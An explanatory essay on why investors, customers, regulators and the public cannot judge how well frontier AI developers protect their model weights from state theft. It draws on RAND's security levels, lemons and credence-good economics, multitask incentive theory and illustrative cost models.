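# Why outsiders cannot see how secure frontier AI developers are, and what that does to security

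## Who needs to judge a frontier developer's security, and what they can see

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies hold files that a foreign intelligence service would like to copy, and they spend money and staff time trying to protect them. People outside the company mostly cannot find out how well those defences would hold against a capable state. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows something relevant that the other does not. Investors, customers and governments still have to make decisions that depend on how secure these companies are. Their ignorance may also weaken security, since a company that is rewarded for looking secure has less reason to pay for strong defences.

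### What there is to steal

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts these weights using huge amounts of text and other data until the model performs well, and anyone who copies the trained weights can run the model.

Stealing a model's weights is attractive partly because running a model costs far less than training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief needs the architecture too, which is the layout the weights fit into, but RAND thought it might be possible to infer that from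 the weights themselves. The stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions on use.

A state may have reasons beyond saving money to steal a model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary, points out that frontier training runs were by then approaching $1 billion, and that US export controls aim to keep the necessary hardware away from rival countries. A government that cannot buy the chips cannot reach the frontier by spending alone, so a finished model is worth a lot to it. Stolen research ideas are harder to use than stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a training technique only helps a thief who has the computing power, data and engineers to use it, while a file of weights gives "immediate, deployable capability".

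Public evidence of how badly states want the weights is indirect. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse six China-based AI firms of large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. It doesn't involve taking the weights, so the campaigns are evidence of demand for the models' capabilities, not of weight theft. As for whether states could steal the weights, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* lists recent Chinese breaches of Microsoft, the US State Department and US telecommunications companies. AI companies are probably not much harder to breach than those organizations.

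### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of the problem uses a scale that RAND built in 2024 from interviews with 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at frontier AI companies. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions of those attackers, with a rough size for each operation.

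| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers firing at random | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million (an insider has far less money but real access) |
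| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A state attacker, meaning an operation run or backed by a government with top-tier capability, could belong to either of the last two rows. The top cyber nations can mount $10 million operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve $1 billion operations for a handful of targets. RAND also makes a weaker claim at the top of the scale. It says an SL4 system can "likely" thwart most of the operations in its row, but describes an SL5 system as one "that could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) relays a Financial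 Times report that security reviews from 2026 put both companies at or just below SL3.

RAND also drew up a list of security measures for each level. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed on some details of SL3, and disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. So even if a company truthfully said it had implemented every measure on the SL5 list, an outsider would still be unsure how secure the company was.

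### Why results are a poor guide

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Clothes are a search good, because shoppers can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because buyers discover its quality by drinking it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), which uses both examples, traces this classification to the economist Phillip Nelson in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Organic food is a credence good, because people can't tell how a carrot was grown by eating it.

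The literature uses the term "credence good" in two ways. The first covers services from experts, such as car mechanics, who know what the customer needs when the customer does not. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), the customer can tell afterwards that the repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. The second covers goods such as organic food, where buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it. Resistance to a state attacker fits the second use better, because an investor or a minister knows well enough that the weights should be kept from theft but cannot see whether the company is doing that. The first use also applies to some extent, since RAND's experts could not agree on how much security would be enough.

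If a developer goes a year without a reported theft, its defences may have held, no capable state may have tried, or someone may have stolen the weights without being noticed. An unnoticed theft is quite possible because copying the weights leaves the original in place and the model keeps running as before. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before discovery, and that many of the national security experts it spoke to said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND counts one leading model, arguably two, whose weights leaked irreversibly. Those leaks are known because copies appeared online, but a spy agency has no reason to publish weights it steals.

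A year with no publicly known theft is weak evidence that a developer is secure if few thefts become public. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a strong developer has a 2% chance of losing its weights in any given year, a weak one has a 30% chance, and one theft in ten becomes public. The probability of a year with no publicly known theft is then 99.8% for a strong developer and 97% for a weak one. An outsider who starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be strong or weak should be 50.7% confident that it is strong after one such year, and only 57% confident after ten. If every theft became public, ten such years would raise that confidence to 97%, and security would be an experience good, though one that takes years to judge.

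Reputation may not protect the buyer either. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that letting sellers build up a reputation had little effect on the market's efficiency, whereas requiring them to provide sufficient quality had a large effect. Those buyers learned afterwards whether the product had solved their problem. Buyers of protection against a state often would not, so sellers' reputations would be based on even less information.

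### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Outsiders can lack two kinds of information. *Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (2012) describes an insurer who cannot tell risky customers from safe ones before signing a contract, and cannot see how carelessly they behave afterwards. Economists call the first problem hidden quality (or adverse selection) and the second hidden effort (or moral hazard). A used car's bad gearbox is an example of hidden quality, because it is bad however the seller behaves, while a night watchman who may be asleep is an example of hidden effort.

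*Pricing and Investments in Internet Security* (2011) presents a small model of hidden effort. After signing an insurance contract, each customer spends an amount *x* on defending itself. This spending lowers the probability *p* that an attack harms the customer, but the insurer cannot observe *x*.

A frontier developer is in much the same position as the customer. It chooses its *x* repeatedly, when it decides how many employees can access the weights, how fast to install software updates, and whether to grant a research team an exception the week before a launch. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Managers in a hurry will be most tempted to relax those same measures.

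Some of a developer's security resembles hidden quality, because a data centre can take years to rebuild and its security therefore partly reflects old decisions. But much of the protection decays once people stop working at it, so the problem is mostly one of hidden effort. A single good inspection is enough for the gearbox, but an inspection of the watchman covers only the night of the visit. The independent audits that some people now propose for AI companies have the same limit. The textbook alternative is to pay by results. An insurer can do this to some extent because customers who suffer losses send in claims, but a state's copying of a set of weights may never lead to a claim.

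### What each outsider can see

**Investors** can read the accounts, ask about the security budget and question the head of security. Those with large stakes may also hear about incidents in confidence. Spending is the easiest of these things to compare between companies, but it is a poor guide to security. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A company with superb software defences might still have an employee who takes bribes. Investors cannot see whether a company's defences as a whole would withstand a serious state operation, yet they have to decide whether to fund it, at what valuation, and whether to back managers who want to slow down for the sake of security. RAND's SL4 list also has the developer vetting its investors, since at that level they are themselves a possible route for attackers.

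Business customers see the service, the contract, and whatever certificates and questionnaire answers the sales team provides. Most of that paperwork concerns the customer's own data, and a company could protect that data well but its model weights badly. Customers have to choose a supplier and decide how much to entrust to it. Weight theft probably has little influence on that choice, since the customer's service would continue unchanged and most of the harm would fall on other people. The exception is a customer that runs the model on its own machines. RAND includes this case among the environments that need protecting. Such a customer can inspect its own part of the defences, but its machines are also another place from which the weights could be stolen.

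**Regulators** need to judge a developer's security to decide how much security to require before it trains or deploys a more dangerous model, and how much help to offer, given that RAND expected SL5 to need assistance from the national security community. They can request documents and, where the law gives them the power, demand them. AI Frontiers nonetheless wrote in 2025 that US policymakers could not verify the measures that protect models from theft, and that it was impossible to say exactly which RAND level each company had reached. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release, with the companies' consent, but those tests measure what a model can do, not how well its owner guards it. RAND also accepts that developers hold information about their security that they cannot responsibly share, and its SL4 list has them treat parts of the weight-protection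 system as sensitive. Unlike other outsiders, governments have intelligence services that may learn of a break-in the victim has missed, though the news may not reach the regulator.

Cloud partners, the companies whose data centres store and run the weights, see much more of the physical side. They know who enters the building, choose or install much of the hardware, and can watch the volume of traffic leaving their network, which helps when the weights are terabytes in size. They cannot see the developer's laptops, internal permissions, hiring, or any copies of the weights kept elsewhere, and RAND notes that one less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive defences. Their main decision is whether to pay for specialised facilities, since SL4 may require changes to how data centres are set up. The developer sees less of the physical security it depends on, because the guards and equipment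 belong to another company.

The public has the least information. It sees published safety policies, press reports and the occasional leak, and has no contract that would let it ask for more. Yet if a stolen model helped someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, members of the public would be among the victims. They have to make a political decision about how far to trust the companies' assurances and how much regulation to demand.

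There are three main positions on how well outsiders can judge a developer's security and how that affects it. The security economists Anderson and Moore argue a version of the first, that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing by providing it. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues for the second, that sellers are as ill-informed as buyers. The third is that outsiders can learn enough for their purposes and that some of the secrecy is necessary. The disagreement depends on four questions: what developers' public claims reveal, whether anyone would detect a theft of model weights and make it public, whether disclosure duties and penalties make firms more secure, and whether outsiders can use audits, certificates and technical proofs to tell strong security from weak.

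## The argument that hidden quality discourages real security

Anderson and Moore wrote about ordinary software, but their reasoning applies fairly easily to frontier developers. Strong security is expensive, and it immediately ties up engineers, slows research and annoys staff who lose access to things they used to have. When it works, nothing is stolen, but outsiders cannot tell this apart from a theft that nobody noticed. A competitor can spend a fraction of the money on a published policy, a certificate and a well-known head of security, and investors and customers will treat the two companies about equally. The careful company therefore has higher costs and later releases but wins no more business than its competitor.

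The argument holds even if everyone is honest. Managers who sincerely want to protect the weights still have to justify delaying a launch for a benefit that no customer will ever see, and they have to justify it to a board. The problem doesn't fade as the industry matures, because buyers can't learn from experience if they never find out whether the weights were safe. If investors started caring more about security, developers might just get more certificates without improving their security.

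### From used cars to security products

The underlying idea comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), in which the American economist George Akerlof asked why a nearly new car sells for so much less than a new one. His answer was that owners learn whether their car is any good and buyers can't, so a disproportionate share of the cars on offer are bad ones, known in America as lemons. In a lemons market, buyers can't tell good products from bad, so they pay only for average quality, which drives good sellers out.

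Security economists usually tell a simpler version of Akerlof's example, which Anderson and Moore gave in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 lemons worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. A car picked at random is worth $1,500 on average, so buyers will offer at most that. No owner of a good car accepts, and the good cars leave the market. Once buyers realise that only lemons are left, the price drops to about $1,000. Good cars then go unsold even when a buyer would have paid $2,100 for one if she could have been sure of its quality.

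Hidden quality doesn't always drive good sellers out of a market, because strong enough demand can keep them in. Suppose buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. A random car is then worth $2,250 to them on average, so they are willing to pay the $2,000 that owners of good cars insist on, and all 100 cars sell. With these numbers, the good cars disappear only if buyers value cars at less than a third more than owners do.

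The damage is worse in Akerlof's own model, where no car sells even though buyers value every car more than its owner does. Quality is spread evenly along a continuous range from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, owners offer every car of quality 1 or below. Those cars average 0.5 in quality and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners then withdraw the best of the remaining cars. At any price *p*, the cars on offer average *p*/2 in quality and are worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer.

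Akerlof also noticed that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to all the sellers together. This part of his paper may fit AI best. If politicians and investors think of AI companies as a group with middling security, a developer that improves its defences raises every company's reputation a little, and its own hardly more than its competitors'.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used the lemons model to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even in fairly competitive markets. He added that the problem gets worse when the people who choose a product aren't the ones who suffer when it fails. Managers often buy from a big-name supplier even though they know the product is mediocre, because nobody gets fired for that choice. A manager buying access to an AI model is in the same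 position and has even less reason to worry about the security of the weights.

Anderson and Moore wrote that software buyers reward new features, being first to market, and being the dominant supplier, rather than security. Secure software needs slow testing and a simple design, which make all three harder to achieve. Their example in *Information Security Economics* is antivirus software. If users cannot tell a good $20 product from a bad $10 one, they might as well buy the cheap one, and sellers then compete on price alone.

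In *A Security Market for Lemons*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) described the Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said that French intelligence had commissioned and approved it. The website Tweakers.net found that the stick had no self-destruct feature, that its password was easy to bypass, and that its data wasn't encrypted. Schneier admitted that he couldn't tell whether a competing stick that another manufacturer had sent him was any better, because both companies made the same claims. A properly secure stick costs more, reaches the market later and has fewer features, so he expected it to lose to less secure ones. He thought the same thing had happened with firewalls, which filter a network's traffic. More than a hundred had once competed, and the ones that won were easy to set up and didn't bother users.

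These are examples, not measurements. Schneier gives no test results comparing the firewalls that won with the ones that lost, and buyers might have chosen convenience even if they could have judged security perfectly. The Secustick is also partly a counterexample, because its maker seems to have withdrawn it after its weak security was exposed. A frontier developer with a comparable gap between its claims and its defences would be much harder to catch, because nobody can buy its data centre and take it apart, as anyone could with a Secustick.

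One objection, from a mailing-list message quoted in *interesting paper on the economics of security* (Leichter, 2007), is that used cars are unique and security products are not. This is fair for memory sticks, since one good test covers every copy. But frontier developers are more like used cars in this respect, because each has its own buildings, staff and internal systems, all of which keep changing.

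### Where the comparison with used cars breaks down

The most dramatic prediction of Akerlof's model, that sellers of good products leave the market, doesn't apply to frontier developers. Used-car buyers are unsure of the quality of the car itself, whereas a developer's customers pay for access to a model, which they can judge reasonably well by using it. They can't judge how well the company guards the weights, but they aren't paying for that. A developer with an excellent model and excellent security will therefore stay in the market even if buyers refuse to pay extra for the security, but it will be tempted to cut the security budget. If the argument is right, we should expect companies with strong security to let it weaken.

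Investors are more like car buyers, because a share in a developer loses value if someone steals the company's main asset. If investors can't tell which developers are well protected, they will discount every valuation by roughly the same amount, and a well-protected company will be undervalued because its competitors are poorly protected.

The other difference is that the owner of a used car is largely stuck with its quality, whereas a developer's security depends mostly on hidden effort, which the developer can raise or lower at any time. Better incentives could therefore lead a developer with weak security to make it strong, but a developer whose security was strong last year can let it slip this year without anyone outside noticing.

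Anderson and Moore say that the software market is sometimes worse than a lemons market, because even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is. *The Market for Silver Bullets* goes further and rejects the lemons explanation for that reason. But the argument from hidden effort still holds when the seller knows little about how secure it is. A company may not know whether it could stop a foreign intelligence service, but still know that it granted 40 exceptions to its access rules last month.

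### Effort goes to what outsiders can measure

Outsiders can reward a developer for the security work they see, such as policies, certificates and announcements, but this is not always better than rewarding nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when it isn't in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which studies a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them.

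Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the test answers. When factories pay by the piece, workers likewise produce more goods of lower quality or wear out the machines.

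When tasks compete for the same hours, a worker spends each hour on whichever task pays most for it. If one task pays nothing because nobody can measure it, every hour goes to the task that pays. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a sharper result for a builder renovating a house, where the homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. They assume that the job is worthless without any care, and that the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. With a flat fee, the builder will divide that work as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality makes the builder stop taking care, which makes the job worthless. The best contract therefore pays a flat fee, even though the homeowner wants the work finished on time.

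For a developer, the measured task is producing policies, certificates and announcements. The unmeasured task is the work that would hinder a state attacker, such as removing old access rights, hunting for intruders who may not be there, and refusing a research team's request for an exception. Suppose a security team has 100 working days this quarter, and a certificate needs 60 of them. If the certificate wins customers and the hunt for intruders wins none, the team's managers will probably ask for the certificate. Schneier saw the same thing among product reviewers, who compared firewalls by how many packets of data they handled per second because that was easy to measure.

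But do the two tasks really compete? Holmstrom and Milgrom's mathematics makes a lot depend on this. Suppose a worker performs two tasks and the employer can measure only the first, without error. Leaving aside some conditions, the best reward for a unit of the measured task is

*B*₁ − *kB*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value of one more unit of the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and *k* is how many units of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of paperwork is worth 1 and a unit of real protection is worth 5. If each unit of paperwork displaces 0.3 units of protection, the best reward is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and outsiders would do better to discourage the paperwork. If preparing for a certificate instead leads staff to find and fix real security holes, so that each unit of paperwork adds 0.3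 units of protection, the best reward is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is more than the paperwork itself is worth.

So the case against rewarding certificates rests on an empirical claim about *k*, and *k* probably differs from one certificate to another. Listing every machine that holds a copy of the weights is paperwork, but it can also help a company find unguarded copies, whereas writing a statement of principles is unlikely to do so.

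Some of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies are hard to use here. A homeowner can decide not to offer a bonus for punctuality, but no single outsider sets the rewards for an AI developer. If one investor ignores certificates, customers will still ask for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, which is more practical. A developer could hire a compliance team, pay it for passing audits, and keep the engineers who protect the weights out of that process. But the two teams would still compete for money, and the compliance team would find it much easier to show results.

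### When strong security pays

All this can be put into a small model. Suppose strong security costs *C* and prevents theft completely. Without it, a state steals the weights with probability *s*, and the theft costs the developer *V*, for instance in sales lost to a foreign company that runs the same model. The developer loses *V* whether or not it ever finds out why. With probability *d* the theft happens and also becomes public. In that case customers, investors and politicians make the developer lose a further amount *L*. Building strong security pays when

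*sV* + *dL* > *C*

Suppose *s* is 0.3, *V* is $1 billion, *L* is $5 billion and *C* is $500 million. Suppose also that half of all thefts are detected and a fifth of those become public. Then *d* is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.03. The direct loss contributes $300 million and the loss of reputation $150 million, for a total of $450 million. This is $50 million less than *C*, so the company saves $50 million by keeping its security weak. If every theft became public, *d* would be 0.3 and the total would be $1.8 billion, far more than *C*, so the company would have a clear reason to choose strong security.

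The table varies these invented numbers.

| Case | *sV* | *dL* | Total | Does a $500 million programme pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theft in ten becomes public | $300m | $150m | $450m | No |
| Every theft becomes public | $300m | $1,500m | $1,800m | Yes |
| Every theft becomes public, but *L* is only $500m | $300m | $150m | $450m | No |
| 27% of detected thefts become public instead of 20% | $300m | $203m | $503m | Barely |
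| One theft in ten becomes public, and a hidden theft costs the developer nothing in sales (*V* = 0) | $0 | $150m | $150m | No |
| Strong security cuts the yearly risk to 2% instead of zero | $280m | $140m | $420m | No |

In the fourth row, a slightly higher chance of publicity is enough to change the company's decision, so the model doesn't prove that developers will spend too little. The answer depends on *d*, *L* and *V*. The experts who told RAND that most top-level attacks never become public give some reason to think that *d* is small. *L* depends on how harshly customers, markets and courts treat a company after a breach. As for *V*, the developer might lose no sales if a spy agency uses the stolen model only for its own work.

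The lecture slides *Incentives and Information Security* (Anderson, Moore and colleagues, 2009) express the same condition in terms of temptation. In this account, hidden misbehaviour arises when the gain from it exceeds the expected penalty under poor observation but not under good observation. The company in the example gains $200 million by skimping on security, because it saves $500 million and expects $300 million in direct losses. Its expected penalty is $150 million if one theft in ten becomes public and $1.5 billion if all of them do.

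The formula leaves out the rewards for looking secure because weak and strong developers can both get them. Suppose a certificate and a published policy cost $20 million and bring in $300 million of extra business. Both kinds of developer gain $280 million, so the choice between weak and strong security doesn't change. Rewards for looking secure do harm when the certificate uses up staff or money that would otherwise have gone into protection, which is again the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. If only a strong developer could get the certificate, the $280 million would count in favour of real security, raising the total to $730 million and making strong security worth the money.

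A company can also choose how much real security to buy. A longer survey that shares its main title with the 2006 paper describes a model by the economists Gordon and Loeb in which a firm may do best by spending only a small fraction of the loss it expects. Anderson and Moore report this as a reason companies can leave known weaknesses alone.

Invisibility affects only the *dL* term. There is another reason to expect too little security, and it would remain even if every theft became public. Much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people who have no dealings with the developer, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the stolen model helped to carry out. Suppose a theft does $10 billion of damage to such people. With *s* at 0.3, a programme that prevents the theft is worth $3.3 billion to everyone together, but only $1.8 billion to the developer, even if every theft becomes public.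 The developer would therefore turn down a $2.5 billion programme that society should want.

Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian. Computer users might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but they would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals using their computers to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The reason is that the users don't pay for the damage, not that quality is hidden from them.

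He makes a similar point about whole companies by comparing bank fraud across countries. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Customers there knew their money was gone, but the banks became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that making losses visible may achieve little if the company guarding the system doesn't have to pay for them.

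### A laboratory test of four remedies

Laboratory experiments can compare liability with other remedies. The experiment by Dulleck and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four remedies, and found a large effect from requiring sufficient quality and little from reputation. Students played in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had an even chance of needing a high-quality repair, which cost the seller 6 points, or a low-quality repair, which cost 2. A sufficient repair was worth 10 points to the buyer and an insufficient one nothing. Only the seller knew which repair the buyer needed. Either side could stay out of the market and collect 1.6 points.

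Under liability, the seller had to provide a repair good enough for the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, the buyer could see which repair the seller carried out, so the seller had to charge the right price for it, but the repair could still be inadequate. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With competition, buyers could compare all four sellers' prices and choose among them. Dulleck and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

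| Rule for sellers | No reputation or competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Standard theory predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability. A seller could post prices of 6 and 10, earn 4 points on either repair, and have no reason to choose the wrong one. Sellers posted prices like that only about 4% of the time. They mostly preferred 6 and 8, which earned 4 points on the cheap repair but only 2 on the good one. Buyers who needed the good repair then got the cheap one in 60% of cases, compared with 53% with no rule.

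The results for reputation and competition are more troubling for anyone who hopes the market will sort out AI security. Without any rule, reputation raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 63%, and competition raised it to 73%. Reputation also reduced overcharging. When buyers needed only the cheap repair and got it, sellers charged them for the good one 62% of the time, down from 88%. But neither remedy improved the repairs. Buyers who needed the good repair got the cheap one in 56% of cases with reputation and 73% with competition, against 53% with neither. With reputation, buyers earned an average of 0.75 points a round, less than half what they would have earned by not trading. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may even have made buyers too trusting.

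However, 27% of sellers provided the right repair in all 16 rounds even when no rule, reputation or competition gave them an incentive to do so. This counts against the strongest form of the lemons argument, that every seller will drift towards minimum quality. Some developers may likewise protect their weights well because their managers think it matters, though outsiders would struggle to tell which ones.

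The experiment is an imperfect guide to frontier developers. The participants were students who earned 14 euros on average, and a cheated buyer lost a few points and nobody else was hurt. Buyers also knew when a repair had failed, whereas outsiders often wouldn't know that a developer's weights had been stolen. But the experiment may understate what reputation can do, because buyers knew only their own history with a seller. Dulleck and colleagues note that reputation had a much larger effect in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, possibly because buyers in those experiments always detected cheating. That explanation fits the *dL* model well, since cheating harms a seller's reputation only if buyers find out about it.

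The large effect of liability needs the most caution. In the laboratory, the rules made inadequate repairs impossible, so nobody had to sue or prove anything. A law can only make a developer pay after its model weights have been stolen. Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability requires some way of verifying the outcome, so a developer would not be held liable if a state copied the weights and nobody noticed.

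## The argument that developers cannot measure their own security either

To work out whether strong security is worth the money, a developer needs to know how likely a theft is and how much of that risk its defences would remove. According to the second of the three main views, it knows neither. Its managers would then know little more about its security than its investors do, so they couldn't reveal how secure the company is.

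### Grigg's market for silver bullets

Ian Grigg, who writes the Financial Cryptography blog, set out this view in 2008 in *The Market for Silver Bullets*. Software engineers call a product a silver bullet when its seller promises great results but has no sound way to back up the promise. Grigg sorted markets by who knows the quality of the goods.

| | Buyer knows | Buyer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
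| **Seller knows** | Efficient markets | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller doesn't know** | "Limes" (insurance) | Silver bullets (security) |

Akerlof's example, used cars, belongs in the top right box. In insurance, the buyer knows more than the seller, because drivers know better than insurers how carelessly they drive.

Grigg put security in the last box because it is hard to test. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it switches on and beeps, but finding out whether it stops burglars is much harder. The owner could hire a burglar to try, but that burglar might be incompetent or dishonest, and the next one would look for different gaps. The manufacturer has the same problem, because real burglars don't take part in its tests, and they change their methods to get round whatever it has tested for.

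Security economists had tended to assume that if buyers are ignorant, sellers must be informed. Grigg calls this a failure of logic. He quotes the security researcher Ravi Sandhu, who wrote that people in the field were clueless about what is good enough, and he points to contracts in which sellers refuse to promise that a product suits the buyer's purpose. This evidence is thin, because it is anecdotal, as Grigg admits, and because a seller who knew its product was bad would also refuse to make that promise.

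His arithmetic is more persuasive. A security measure is worth the expected loss multiplied by the share of that loss it removes. A measure that halves both the chance of an attack and the damage from one removes three quarters of the expected loss. The developer in the earlier invented example expected to lose $300 million in sales to theft. Suppose a new measure costs $100 million. It would save $30 million if it removed 10% of the risk and $270 million if it removed 90%, so it is worth buying only in the second case. Even an honest, well-run developer has no financial basis for the decision if it can't tell 10% from 90%.

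### Why companies copy one another

Grigg thinks that companies that can't tell which defences work choose whichever will be easiest to justify after a breach. A breach causes direct losses, such as stolen money, and bad publicity, which can cost more. Competitors make the publicity worse by pointing out whatever the victim failed to do, because they worry that customers will suspect them too.

Suppose three companies each use a different security product. If an attacker breaks into one, the other two can blame it for lacking their products. Each company can avoid this blame by buying all three, whether or not the products keep attackers out, so soon they all have the same set and call it best practice. After that, a company that drops a product exposes itself to blame, and one that wants to add a fourth meets resistance from competitors, who would have to buy it too and can avoid the expense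 by ridiculing the idea.

A frontier developer has the same reason to be conventional. If it lost its weights, people would be more likely to put the loss down to bad luck if it held all the usual certificates than if it had spent its budget on an unusual defence. Attackers also know what the usual defences are. Grigg gives the example of American banking, where regulators began insisting on a second login check in late 2004. Within a year, before the banks had made the change, security researchers had spotted attacks that got round it from inside the customer's web browser.

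A security measure that has stopped real attacks is worth copying, but it is difficult to find out which measures have. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (2019) examines a widely used list of security measures. The list's promoters said that every priority measure could be shown to stop or mitigate a known attack, and that the US State Department had found a close match between the list and 3,085 attacks on its own systems. But nobody published the data, so a company adopting the list had to take this on trust.

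AI companies may not yet have a convention for stopping attacks by states, since the experts whom Nevo, Karpur and colleagues interviewed for RAND's 2024 report disagreed too much about the top two security levels to suggest one. But the report's published list gives companies something to converge on, and it is based mainly on expert opinion. RAND built its 2026 levels for protecting research ideas in a similar way, from talks with experts, a literature review and a gap analysis. This is sensible when nobody has data on results, but if the experts share a mistaken belief, every company that follows the list will share it.

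### Why lists of required measures grow

Grigg gives a social explanation for the slow turnover of best practice, but there is also a logical one. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that although a successful attack proves a system insecure, no observation can prove one secure, because a system that has survived until today may fail tomorrow.

Because nobody can ever identify a secure system, nobody can refute the claim that a security measure is necessary, meaning that every secure system has it. That would require finding a secure system without the measure. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't show that longer passwords are unnecessary, because a thief might still guess it. By contrast, one theft from a system that has a measure refutes the claim that the measure is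 sufficient, meaning that every system with it is secure.

A new attack can therefore show that a security measure is needed, but no observation can show that one is unnecessary. RAND's experts, for example, disagree about how many employees should have access to the weights. If a developer gives 500 people access and has never had a known theft, that doesn't prove the stricter experts wrong.

A weaker claim, that a measure makes theft less likely, is still hard to disprove. If companies that use the measure do no better than companies that don't, its supporters have plausible explanations. The measure might be a second line of defence, which makes no difference until the first one fails. Attackers might have found an easier way in for the time being. Or attacks might be so rare that the comparison was too small to detect a difference. Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions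 under which the measure should make a visible difference. A developer could make a claim that a test can disprove, such as that an intruder who has stolen one engineer's password will still be unable to copy the weights within a month.

Security measures that are each reasonable can be impossible to follow all at once. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each would have to remember as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Similarly, if a developer adopted every measure that any expert called necessary, its researchers might no longer be able to work.

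In *Uncertainty in security* (2025), Martijn Dekker, head of security at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and a part-time professor, applies Herley's argument to large organisations. He thinks executives who are personally liable for security failures will keep approving new measures and rarely approve removing one. Old measures then pile up and make systems more complex, which is itself a risk. In 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers it was supposed to protect.

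But lists of security rules do sometimes shrink. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, forbids services from making users change their passwords periodically or mix different types of character. Nine years earlier, Herley had found no good evidence for either rule. Passwords may be an unusually easy case, because the rules inconvenienced nearly everyone who uses a computer and researchers have huge numbers of accounts to study. By contrast, only a few companies hold frontier model weights.

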